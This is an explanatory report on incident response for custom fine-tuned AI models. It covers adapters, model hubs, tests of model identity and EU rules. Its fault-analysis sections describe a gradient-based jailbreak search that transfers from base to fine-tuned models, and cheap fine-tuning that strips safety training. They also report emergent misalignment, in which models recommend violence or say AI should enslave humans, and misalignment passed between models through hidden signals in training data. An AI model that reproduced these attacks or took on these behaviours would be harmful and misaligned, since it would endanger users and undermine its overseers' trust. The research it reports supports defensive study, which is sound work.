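# Monitoring and incident response when millions of distinct custom AI models are deployed

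## What custom models are and how incidents are handled

A custom AI model is one that someone has altered for a particular user, organisation or task, usually by training an existing model further. A law firm might train one on its own contracts, or a hobbyist might train one on a single author's novels. An incident is an event in which a deployed model causes harm, or nearly does. Incident response means noticing the event, finding out what went wrong, limiting the damage and restoring a system that works properly.

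Customisation weakens the assumption behind most AI incident plans that there are only a few flagship models, each controlled by a company that can monitor and withdraw it. By late 2026, the main public site for sharing models held more than three million, many with very few users, and companies keep an unknown number of others private. When one of these models gives dangerous advice, the developer of the model it was built from may not know and may be unable to stop it.

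### From base model to custom model

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. To produce text, a computer turns the conversation so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in dozens of successive layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights are set during training, when software scores the model's output, calculates how each weight contributed to the score, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After billions of these shifts the model works, but no engineer chose any individual weight, and a person can't tell how the model will behave by looking at the weights.

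Fine-tuning continues this process from where the original developer stopped. The existing model is called the base model, and the new training dataset can be small. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of good answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader instead. In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the model produces several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some companies first train the base model on a large body of text from their own field. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, the newsletter writer Ben Lorica (2026) reports that the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters did this with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a mixture of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of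 words). He also reports that when the company first tried a lighter method, the model got better at the tasks it was trained for but worse at others. A customiser who tests only the target task will miss such damage.

The lighter method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is the main reason customisation has become cheap. LoRA leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, alongside them. For example, a model with seven billion weights might have 32 layers, each with four square matrices, 4,096 numbers on a side, in the part of the network that relates words to one another. One such matrix, W, holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns), so that the layer multiplies by W + BA.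 Training changes only B and A, which together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W.

There are 128 such matrices in the model, so the adapter has 16,777,216 numbers, about a quarter of one per cent of the base model's seven billion. At two bytes each, that is 34 megabytes, against 14 gigabytes for the base. Storing a full model for each of a million customers would take 14 petabytes, while a million adapters take 34 terabytes, which fits on a couple of large hard drives, plus one copy of the base. The width of the thin matrices, 16 in this example, is the adapter's rank. Using a low rank assumes that the desired change in behaviour is simple enough to be captured with so few numbers. When it isn't, customers can still pay to train all the weights. Fireworks AI sells a mode, described in its *Full parameter RL tuning* guide, that does this by setting the LoRA rank to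 zero.

An adapter can be distributed as a separate file, or its owner can merge it into the base model by permanently adding BA to W, then publish the result as a full-sized model that shows no visible sign of the adapter. Another form of merging combines two or more complete models that share a base, for instance by averaging their weights, and needs no training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, which would shrink the 14-gigabyte model to about 3.5 gigabytes and let it run on an ordinary laptop. It is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, though it slightly changes nearly every weight. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the largest hub for publishing and downloading models, reports that individuals and small collectives now quantise, adapt and redistribute base models on a large scale. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from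 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

Someone can also change what a model does without changing its weights. Each chat model comes with a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. GGUF, the usual file format for models on personal computers, keeps the template inside the model file, while other formats put it in a separate file next to the weights. The runtime, the software that runs the model, applies the template before every reply. A template can therefore add instructions that never appear in the chat window, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

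Stored memory also changes the text the model receives. The software around the model saves notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to that text in later conversations. OpenAI brought memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and Anthropic brought it to Claude in September 2025, according to *马斯克前联创洽谈10亿美元巨融，要造一个真正归你的AI* (2026), an article about the startup River AI from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Two people with memory switched on can get different answers to the same question even though they use identical weights. For an investigator, memory has a large advantage over fine-tuning because a person can read the notes and delete the bad one.

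### Hosted and downloaded models

The options for dealing with a faulty custom model depend heavily on where it runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider can log every request and switch the model off. LoRA suits hosting well because a host can keep one base model in memory and apply a different customer's adapter to each request. Fireworks AI advertises a service for running several adapters this way.

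OpenAI's wind-down of its fine-tuning platform shows how much control a host has over custom models. New customers can no longer join, and existing customers can start training jobs for only some months more. Models they have already made will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model they were built on. Retiring a base model ends every custom model built on it, regardless of who made it or what it is for. OpenAI's decision is commercial, but a host could also retire a base model in an emergency.

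A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, including laptops and phones, outside the publisher's control. The user gets the file from a hub and opens it with a runtime such as llama.cpp or LM Studio. After that, the model needs no network connection, and the publisher receives no logs. If the publisher deletes the file from the hub, existing copies still work. VentureBeat's *PIN AI launches mobile app* describes a consumer app that runs a personalised assistant on a phone with open DeepSeek or Llama models.

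The boundary is not always clear. When a company runs a downloaded model on rented cloud servers, the cloud provider can shut the servers down but ordinarily does not read the conversations. A model can also cross the boundary if a customer trains it on a host's machines, then takes the finished weights away to run anywhere. The host then has a record of the training but not of the model's later use.

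### How many there are

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face while scanning for malicious files. A repository is a folder that holds one published model, sometimes in several versions. Hugging Face reported more than 2 million for 2025, nearly double the number a year earlier, so the hub seems to have gained about another million since. A good part of the growth comes from people modifying other people's models. Qwen alone had more than 113,000 derivatives by the spring of 2026.

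However, the number of repositories is a poor measure of deployment. Many repositories hold experiments that nobody runs, while one of the most popular models may be running on a great many machines at once. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular, 0.01 per cent of the whole, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one person can download a file repeatedly and automated software tests inflate the numbers for small models. Not all of these models are chatbots. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, a size that Hugging Face associates with search, tagging and document processing.

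Neither this total nor any other public count includes private models, which are adapters that companies train on a host's servers or keep on their own. The safest conclusion is that there are already millions of distinct altered models, that most of the public ones have few users, and that nobody knows how many are in use on a given day. Small audiences make faults harder to detect. Thousands of people may notice the same fault in a popular model within hours, but a model with twelve users may never draw a second complaint to compare with the first.

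### Models for companies and models for individuals

Most of the clear cases of customisation in commercial use come from companies. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched a training service called Tinker in October 2025. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer's own code calls four functions, which generate text from the model, calculate how the weights should change, update them and save the result. Thinking Machines supplies the processors and stores the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's state. This counts fully as altering the weights, and it mostly takes the customer a few lines of code. The service covers base models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and customers have used it to train models for purposes including financial judgement, hardware design and specialised coding.

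Lorica's examples of larger efforts include the coding tool Cursor, which started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Cisco, which trained a small Llama model further on cybersecurity text. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for its final training run and about $40 million on the whole two-year project. Its model handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the work inside the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, handle the rest. When a lawyer gets a bad answer from CoCounsel, the error could therefore have come from any of several models.

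The idea of one model per person has prominent advocates. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes that each user have a model that imitates their personality and values, and argues that prompting a model with frozen weights cannot achieve this, so the weights would have to keep changing as the model learns. River AI, which former xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin unveiled in June 2026, has adopted both the aim and the phrase. Its first product does change weights. Tech Monitor reports that the company's API offers LoRA fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a River chart reproduced by 新智元 contrasts prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, with training on River, which changes them and lets the customer keep the checkpoint. In River's example, one reinforcement learning run costs under $1,000. But the product is for developers, and Babuschkin describes it as a first step, with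 personalisation and continual learning still to come.

First Person Labs is harder to classify. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, presents the company as trying to go beyond ChatGPT's memory and the notes that Anthropic's Claude Code keeps on its users' preferences. That description could fit either a better memory or personal weights, so the company cannot yet count as an example of either.

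Other evidence points to an early stage. Keegan Harris, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wore a camera for 54 hours over a week and fine-tuned two OpenAI models on written summaries of the footage. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?* (Harris, 2025) reports mixed results, although both models learned basic facts about Harris. The company tiny corp, which sells computers for running AI at home, intends its machines to update a model's weights from their owner's use. In *tiny corp's product*, geohot (2026) calls this "many years away", a notable estimate from someone who sells the hardware. Large numbers of people today have a shared model with personal memory, while models with their own weights belong mainly to companies, researchers and hobbyists. At River's prices, that could change quickly.

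### The incident cycle

Computer security has dealt with misbehaving systems for decades, and its vocabulary also applies to custom models. The usual reference in the United States is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST (2025) finalised the third revision in April of that year. NIST's *Incident Response* page divides the life cycle into two levels. Organisations govern, identify and protect continuously to prepare for incidents. They detect, respond and recover each time an incident occurs, and use the lessons to improve their preparation. The previous revision used more concrete labels: preparation; detection and analysis; and containment, eradication and recovery. The blogger kevinchiu923 matches these to the new ones in *From Response to Governance*. Both versions can be summarised as prepare, detect, analyse,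 contain and recover.

Suppose a letting agency uses a custom model to answer its tenants, and the answers start to include the false claim that tenants must pay for repairs that are legally the landlord's responsibility. Preparation would have meant keeping logs, a record of which base model and training data the agency used, and an earlier version to fall back on. Detection means noticing that the answers are wrong, perhaps because a tenant complains. Analysis means finding out whether the error came from the base model, the agency's training examples, the chat template or a stored note. Containment means taking the model offline before more tenants pay, and recovery means replacing it with a corrected one and finding the tenants who have already paid.

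With a hosted model, the agency and its host can do most of this in an afternoon. With a model downloaded to a computer in the agency's office, everything depends on the agency, which may keep no logs and have no staff who know what a base model is. If the error came from a model that hundreds of other agencies also built on, the person who could warn them may never hear of it. NIST addresses organisations that respond to incidents in their own operations. With custom models, a base developer, a customiser, a host or hub, and a user share the job, and each has only part of the evidence and control.

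The cycle reduces to three questions that someone must be able to answer about any incident. Was there misbehaviour? Which model, component and party did it come from? Can it be undone, both in the copy that failed and in every other copy with the same fault?

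## When two deployed models count as the same model

To find every other copy of a faulty model, an investigator needs a rule for what counts as a copy. Suppose the letting agency's false claim about repairs came from a model on a hub. A second agency runs that model compressed to 4 bits, a third runs it merged with another model, and a fourth runs the original weights with a different chat template. Whether all four have "the same model" depends on which of five criteria the investigator applies.

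### Five criteria

The strictest criterion is that the two models' files are identical, bit for bit. The usual way to check is to compare hashes. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice matching hashes mean identical files. The check is quick and needs no knowledge of AI. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any change to the weights changes the hash. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes it.

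Shared weight ancestry is a much looser criterion. Thakur and Khoury count two models as related if they inherit weights from a common ancestor through operations such as fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (removing weights that matter little) or merging in an adapter. Models that started from separate random weights are unrelated, even if they share the same design and data. This relation doesn't show which model came first. A model can have more than one ancestor, which is why Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, define a model's provenance as a set. Among 455 small models from Hugging Face, they found 118 cases of a model with two known ancestors in a chain and 13 with three.

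Under the behavioural criterion, two models are the same if a statistical test can't distinguish their outputs, regardless of how the models were made.

The fourth criterion compares the complete systems that produce the answers. Two deployments match only if they have the same weights, chat template, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, stored memory, runtime and runtime settings. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. An operator can hash most of these parts and record the hashes. A web search tool is harder to identify this way, because its results change from day to day.

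Finally, the law can treat two deployments as the same model, meaning versions of one product with one responsible provider.

### Testing whether two models behave alike

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines the behavioural criterion exactly. The tester picks a set of prompts. P(y | x) is the probability that a trusted reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the corresponding probability for the model under test. The models are equal on those prompts if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt and every possible answer. The tester can't see these probabilities, only samples of answers, so they test whether the two sets of samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

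Their best-performing test measures how well answers to the same prompt agree, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then combines three averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (agreement within P's answers) + (agreement within Q's answers) − 2 × (agreement between P's and Q's answers)

For example, on a prompt with a one-word answer, the reference might output "yes" 90 per cent of the time and "no" 10 per cent, while the model under test outputs "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. The probability that two answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if both come from the reference, 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if both come from the model under test, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 if one comes from each. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, whereas it would be zero for two identical models.

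With a limited number of samples, even identical models will show some distance by chance. To estimate how much, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ. This test will wrongly flag identical models about 5 per cent of the time.

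Using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of five models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the same weights in 32 bits. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, or 42 weight updates. This worked even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were extracts from Wikipedia.

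Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The model name a service lists is therefore weak evidence of which model it is running.

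A later test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the model under test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the tester generates about 100 answers from a reference model and ranks the tested model's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The tester has to run the reference model locally to get the probabilities, which rules out comparisons with a closed model.

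Neither test can prove that two models are the same. A pass means the tester found no difference on those prompts with that many samples. A model altered to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase will pass unless the test prompts include that phrase. A failure doesn't prove anything is wrong, either. In the Llama audits, the distance between two services correlated only moderately with the difference in their scores on a coding test.

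### The same model in law

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a model that can do many different tasks. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

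For large language models, the guidelines estimate the computation as 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of their examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion = 3.7 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.2 × 10²³.

Suppose a company trains an adapter for this model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 30 million tokens and about 6 × 1.7 billion × 30 million = 3.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 400,000 times below the threshold. The actual computation is smaller still, because training an adapter skips calculating updates for the frozen weights. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so to reach the threshold the modifier would have to train on a third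 as many tokens as the original developer, in this case 12 trillion. The 200 billion tokens that Thomson Reuters used in its two-year project would be a sixtieth of that.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk. The compute for the adapter in the example is still less than 1/100,000 of the lower threshold.

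The one-third test still appears to be in force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says its approach may change as the technology does.

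The Commission could instead have judged modified models by their behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Their framework would either measure changes in a model's abilities and answers directly or use proxies such as the computation and data that went into the modification. Computation is easier to check, and a company can estimate it before training, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. The 42 updates that Gao and colleagues could often detect would not make a model new under the one-third test.

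Whether a changed model counts as the same model also depends on who changed it. If the original provider trains a model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much computation the training takes. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. The Act also has a separate test for AI systems, the products built around models. A system can enter a stricter legal category with no change to its weights if someone puts it to a high-risk use (CERRE, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026).

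### Six hard cases

The table applies the criteria to six pairs of models. The last column assumes that any modification falls below the one-third threshold.

| Pair | Files | Weight ancestry | Behaviour | Complete system | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and 4-bit copy | Different | Shared | Usually different | Different | Same |
| One adapter on two bases | Same adapter, different bases | Shared adapter; bases may be unrelated | Different | Different | Depends on the bases |
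| Merged model and one parent | Different | Partly shared | Usually different | Different | Same, if the parents share a base |
| Student and teacher | Different | None, if the student started from fresh weights | Similar, usually distinguishable | Different | Different, if another company trained the student |
| Same weights, two templates | Same weights; different if the file includes the template | Shared | Depends on the templates | Different | Same |
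| Personal model, last night and tonight | Different | Shared | Often indistinguishable | Different | Same |

Adding an adapter to a different base with matrices of the same size gives a different sum, W + BA, and the resulting model may be useless. People more often move adapters between closely related models, such as two versions of one base model. If the adapter's training data was faulty, the investigator should search for the adapter's hash, since the base models may be fine.

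Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Thakur and Khoury class a student that started from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. That is correct about the weights but could mislead someone planning a recall. If the training examples included false legal advice from the teacher, the student may have learned it, and a search based on weights won't find the student. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques through which a provider may develop a single model. A student made by the teacher's own provider might therefore legally count as the same model as the teacher, even though they share no weights.

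Two deployments with identical weights can give users very different answers if they use different templates. An investigator who checks only the hash of the weights will wrongly conclude that both users have the same model.

The personal model that trains on its owner's data every night, as Gwern proposes, is the hardest case because the model keeps changing. If its provider does the training, it legally remains one model for as long as it exists. If the owner trains it at home, the training would never reach the 12-trillion-token threshold in practice. At 100,000 tokens a night, the owner of the 1.7-billion-parameter model would need more than 300,000 years.

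The result of a behavioural test depends on which version the model is compared with. Each nightly version of a model may be indistinguishable from the one before, yet plainly different from the version of a year ago. A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one can therefore miss slow drift. Comparing every version with a fixed starting point would catch the drift, but would also flag changes that the owner wanted. Some alarms would also occur by chance. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, nightly tests of an unchanged model would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and tests of a million such models would produce about 50,000 a night. A stricter threshold would reduce the number, but would miss more real changes or require more samples.

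Investigating an incident is also difficult, because the version that gave bad advice on Tuesday is gone by Wednesday unless someone saved it. A year of nightly copies of the 34-megabyte adapter described earlier takes about 12 gigabytes, which one person can easily store, but a host with a million users would need 12 petabytes and might keep only the last few weeks. Either way, the model needs a permanent name for the whole series and a dated name for each version.

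### Choosing a unit for each task

The letting agency's investigator would need different units at different stages. Reproducing the false answer takes the complete system, since the cause could be in any part of it. If the fault is in the downloaded weights, their hash lets the hub block that exact file and lets other agencies check whether they have it. Tracing ancestry extends the search to compressed, merged and further trained versions. Later training may have removed the fault, so the investigator still has to test each version by asking it about repairs. Model equality testing is more useful for checking whether a host is serving the model it advertises, or whether a model has changed since its last safety check. The legal unit helps determine who has to report the problem and act on it.

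No single identifier can do all of this. To reproduce an incident, the identifier has to change when someone quantises the model or edits its template, since either could have caused the bad answer. But it has to stay the same through both changes if it is used to find every model at risk from a fault in the base weights.

A single identifier also can't represent ancestry or similar behaviour. If models A and B share an identifier, and so do B and C, then A and C must share it too. But a model can be related to two others that are unrelated to each other. Many models that accept pictures, for example, join an image-reading network from one developer to an unrelated language model from another. Similar behaviour doesn't always carry over from A to C either, as the nightly model shows. A workable record would therefore need separate entries for the hashes of each component, the known parents,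 the version date, the responsible provider, and any behavioural test results with the prompts used.

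## Faults shared by many models and faults confined to one

The number of other models that share the fault in the letting agency's model depends on where the fault came from. If the error about the law came from the base model, every model built on it may repeat the error. If the agency made a mistake in its own training examples, the fault may exist nowhere else. The fault could also have come from training data that another model generated, or from the way someone packaged the model for download.

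### Faults inherited from the base model

Faults in a base model can survive fine-tuning. Some of the best evidence for this concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a jailbreak found on a base model also works on models fine-tuned from it.

Their search method adds 20 tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. It uses the model's weights to estimate which token substitutions would make the reply more likely to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". It tries several hundred substitutions, keeps the best, and repeats this 500 times. The team ran the search on base models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, then tried the resulting prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each, trained on general instructions, code or mathematics. Prompts found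 on a fine-tuned model's own base consistently worked better against it than prompts found on unrelated models.

The search requires the base model's weights but no access to the custom model. A company that keeps its custom model private is therefore still exposed if attackers know which public model it started from. Ordinary safety tests can also miss the problem. When Tan and colleagues sent the harmful requests without the extra tokens, the fine-tuned models refused nearly all of them, just as their base models did.

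A child model starts from its parent's weights, so it can inherit the parent's weaknesses, but a weakness that first appears in the child can't reach the parent (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*).

### Faults introduced by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage something that worked in the base model. In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Most customisers would never do this, but the team also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies. Both models had become more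 willing to comply, though less so than after training on harmful examples. This may be because the new training overwrites the old safety training, or because a model trained to be more helpful also becomes more helpful with harmful requests.

The models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned kept nearly all their refusals, even though some of them had the same base and training data as the other team's models. The two teams used different tests and training settings. Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals, so a customiser has to check whether it has done so in their own model.

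Fine-tuning can cause damage that spreads far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also recommended violence and said that AI should enslave humans when asked about things unrelated to code. On eight such questions it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent. The team calls this spread emergent misalignment.

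In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a security lesson, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. The researchers think the model picks up the apparent intent of an assistant that secretly gives people bad code, and then applies that intent elsewhere.

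The 20 per cent figure overstates how often a typical user would notice the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, repeated this with a second random seed, and compared how the models completed 240 neutral sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code. Three others were misaligned with one seed but not the other.

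Small models aren't necessarily safe, because the result also depends on the training data. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice caused misalignment in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Others have caused misalignment with subtly harmful legal advice, which is close to what the letting agency's training examples might contain.

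The two teams disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the problem. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps. They doubted that early stopping would be enough, because the model's coding was still improving after the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the last apparently safe version had already learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task, though only 75 per cent in one run. However, they counted a version as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant in a test of 720 completions. That test could miss rarer faults that would still matter to a host serving millions of conversations.

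Retraining a misaligned model on good examples may also be less effective than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the models' apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length.

Two companies can separately introduce much the same fault without sharing any training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned models and ranks their attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, by their role in the misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its internal activity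 before the narrow fine-tuning. The base model therefore partly determines how models fine-tuned from it become misaligned, even when the customiser supplies the bad data.

### Faults passed on through another model's data

Customisers often save money by having one model write the training data for another. The second model can copy visible errors in the data, and it can also pick up traits that the data don't appear to contain. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this second effect subliminal learning.

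In their simplest experiment, the researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

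Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the team also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The team deleted 56 per cent of them because they were wrong or looked misaligned, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

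Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version goes as follows. Let g be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output, for whatever inputs the training uses. The change alters the teacher's outputs by about Jg. If a student with the same starting weights is trained to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its weights first move in the direction JᵀJg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

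g · JᵀJg = |Jg|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to the teacher's trait. The dot product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs. The proof covers a single small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will learn. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because a student with different weights has a different J.

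Most of the experiments suggest that hidden transmission depends on a shared starting point. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which an OpenAI developer has said started from the same weights, reliably passed animal preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model did not. A customiser can therefore reduce the risk of hidden transmission by taking training data from a model with an unrelated base, although this doesn't stop visible errors from being passed on.

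The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the animal experiments with open models and adapters of different ranks in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). With one Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf was 8.9 per cent before training, and after training it was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but many customisers use adapters, so their models could still be affected.

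The system prompt mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter with a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. In testing, 97.9 per cent of the answers mentioned a wolf when the same prompt was used, compared with 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt. An investigator who tests the right weights with a different system prompt could therefore conclude that there is no fault.

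Testing a student model for its teacher's known faults may not be enough, either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training a student on a teacher's number sequences often made it more likely to show not only the teacher's trait but also related ones.

### Faults added when the model is packaged

After training, someone may convert the model to another format, quantise it, merge in an adapter, and attach a chat template and default settings. Each step can introduce a fault that the original weights didn't have. A template might leave out the system prompt the model was trained with, or mark the end of the user's message incorrectly. Some people also plant malicious instructions in templates. Behaviour can depend heavily on the system prompt, so a packager who edits it could also expose a fault in the original weights that the publisher's tests never triggered.

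A packaging fault affects everyone who uses that package, but not people who run the same weights from another source. A bug in a runtime such as llama.cpp can affect any models that run on it, even if their weights are unrelated.

### How large the families are

How far an inherited fault spreads depends on how many models share a base. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Publishers can tag a model with the name of its parent and the type of change they made, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. One language model from IBM has 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 children, 5 are fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and only two of the fine-tuned ones have children. Some chains elsewhere on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

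Fine-tuned models are heavily concentrated in a few families. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and 119,795,843 pairs of siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent). Each pair contains two models, so the average fine-tuned model has 2 × 119,795,843 / 191,072, or about 1,250, siblings, compared with nine if every parent had ten children.

These figures cover only declared relationships. The tags are optional, and Ogawa and colleagues note that nobody verifies them. The trees also treat different sizes of the same developer's model as separate families, even though they may share much of their training data. The real overlap between models is probably greater than the trees show.

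Information about models also gets lost from one generation to the next. On average, the parent's model card, which describes the model and its limitations, is about twice as long as the child's. About 30 per cent of derivative models have cards whose wording suggests software wrote them. A warning from the base developer may therefore be missing from the card that the letting agency reads. The stated task differs between parent and child in 23 per cent of cases, and the licence in 15 per cent. Licences tend to become more permissive, often in violation of the parent's terms, according to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Restrictions on dangerous uses can disappear along with the original licence.

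One study found that models derived from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent in their descriptions, licences and other metadata. It didn't test whether these models give the same wrong answers.

### Does variety make failures independent?

A world with millions of varied models might seem safer than a world with a few, because a single fault would not affect everyone. The argument has four premises:

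1. Custom models differ from one another.
2. Because they differ, their failures are independent, so a failure in one model doesn't make a failure in another more likely.
3. If failures are independent, a large share of the models will rarely fail at the same time.
4. A mass failure is worse than the same number of failures spread over time.

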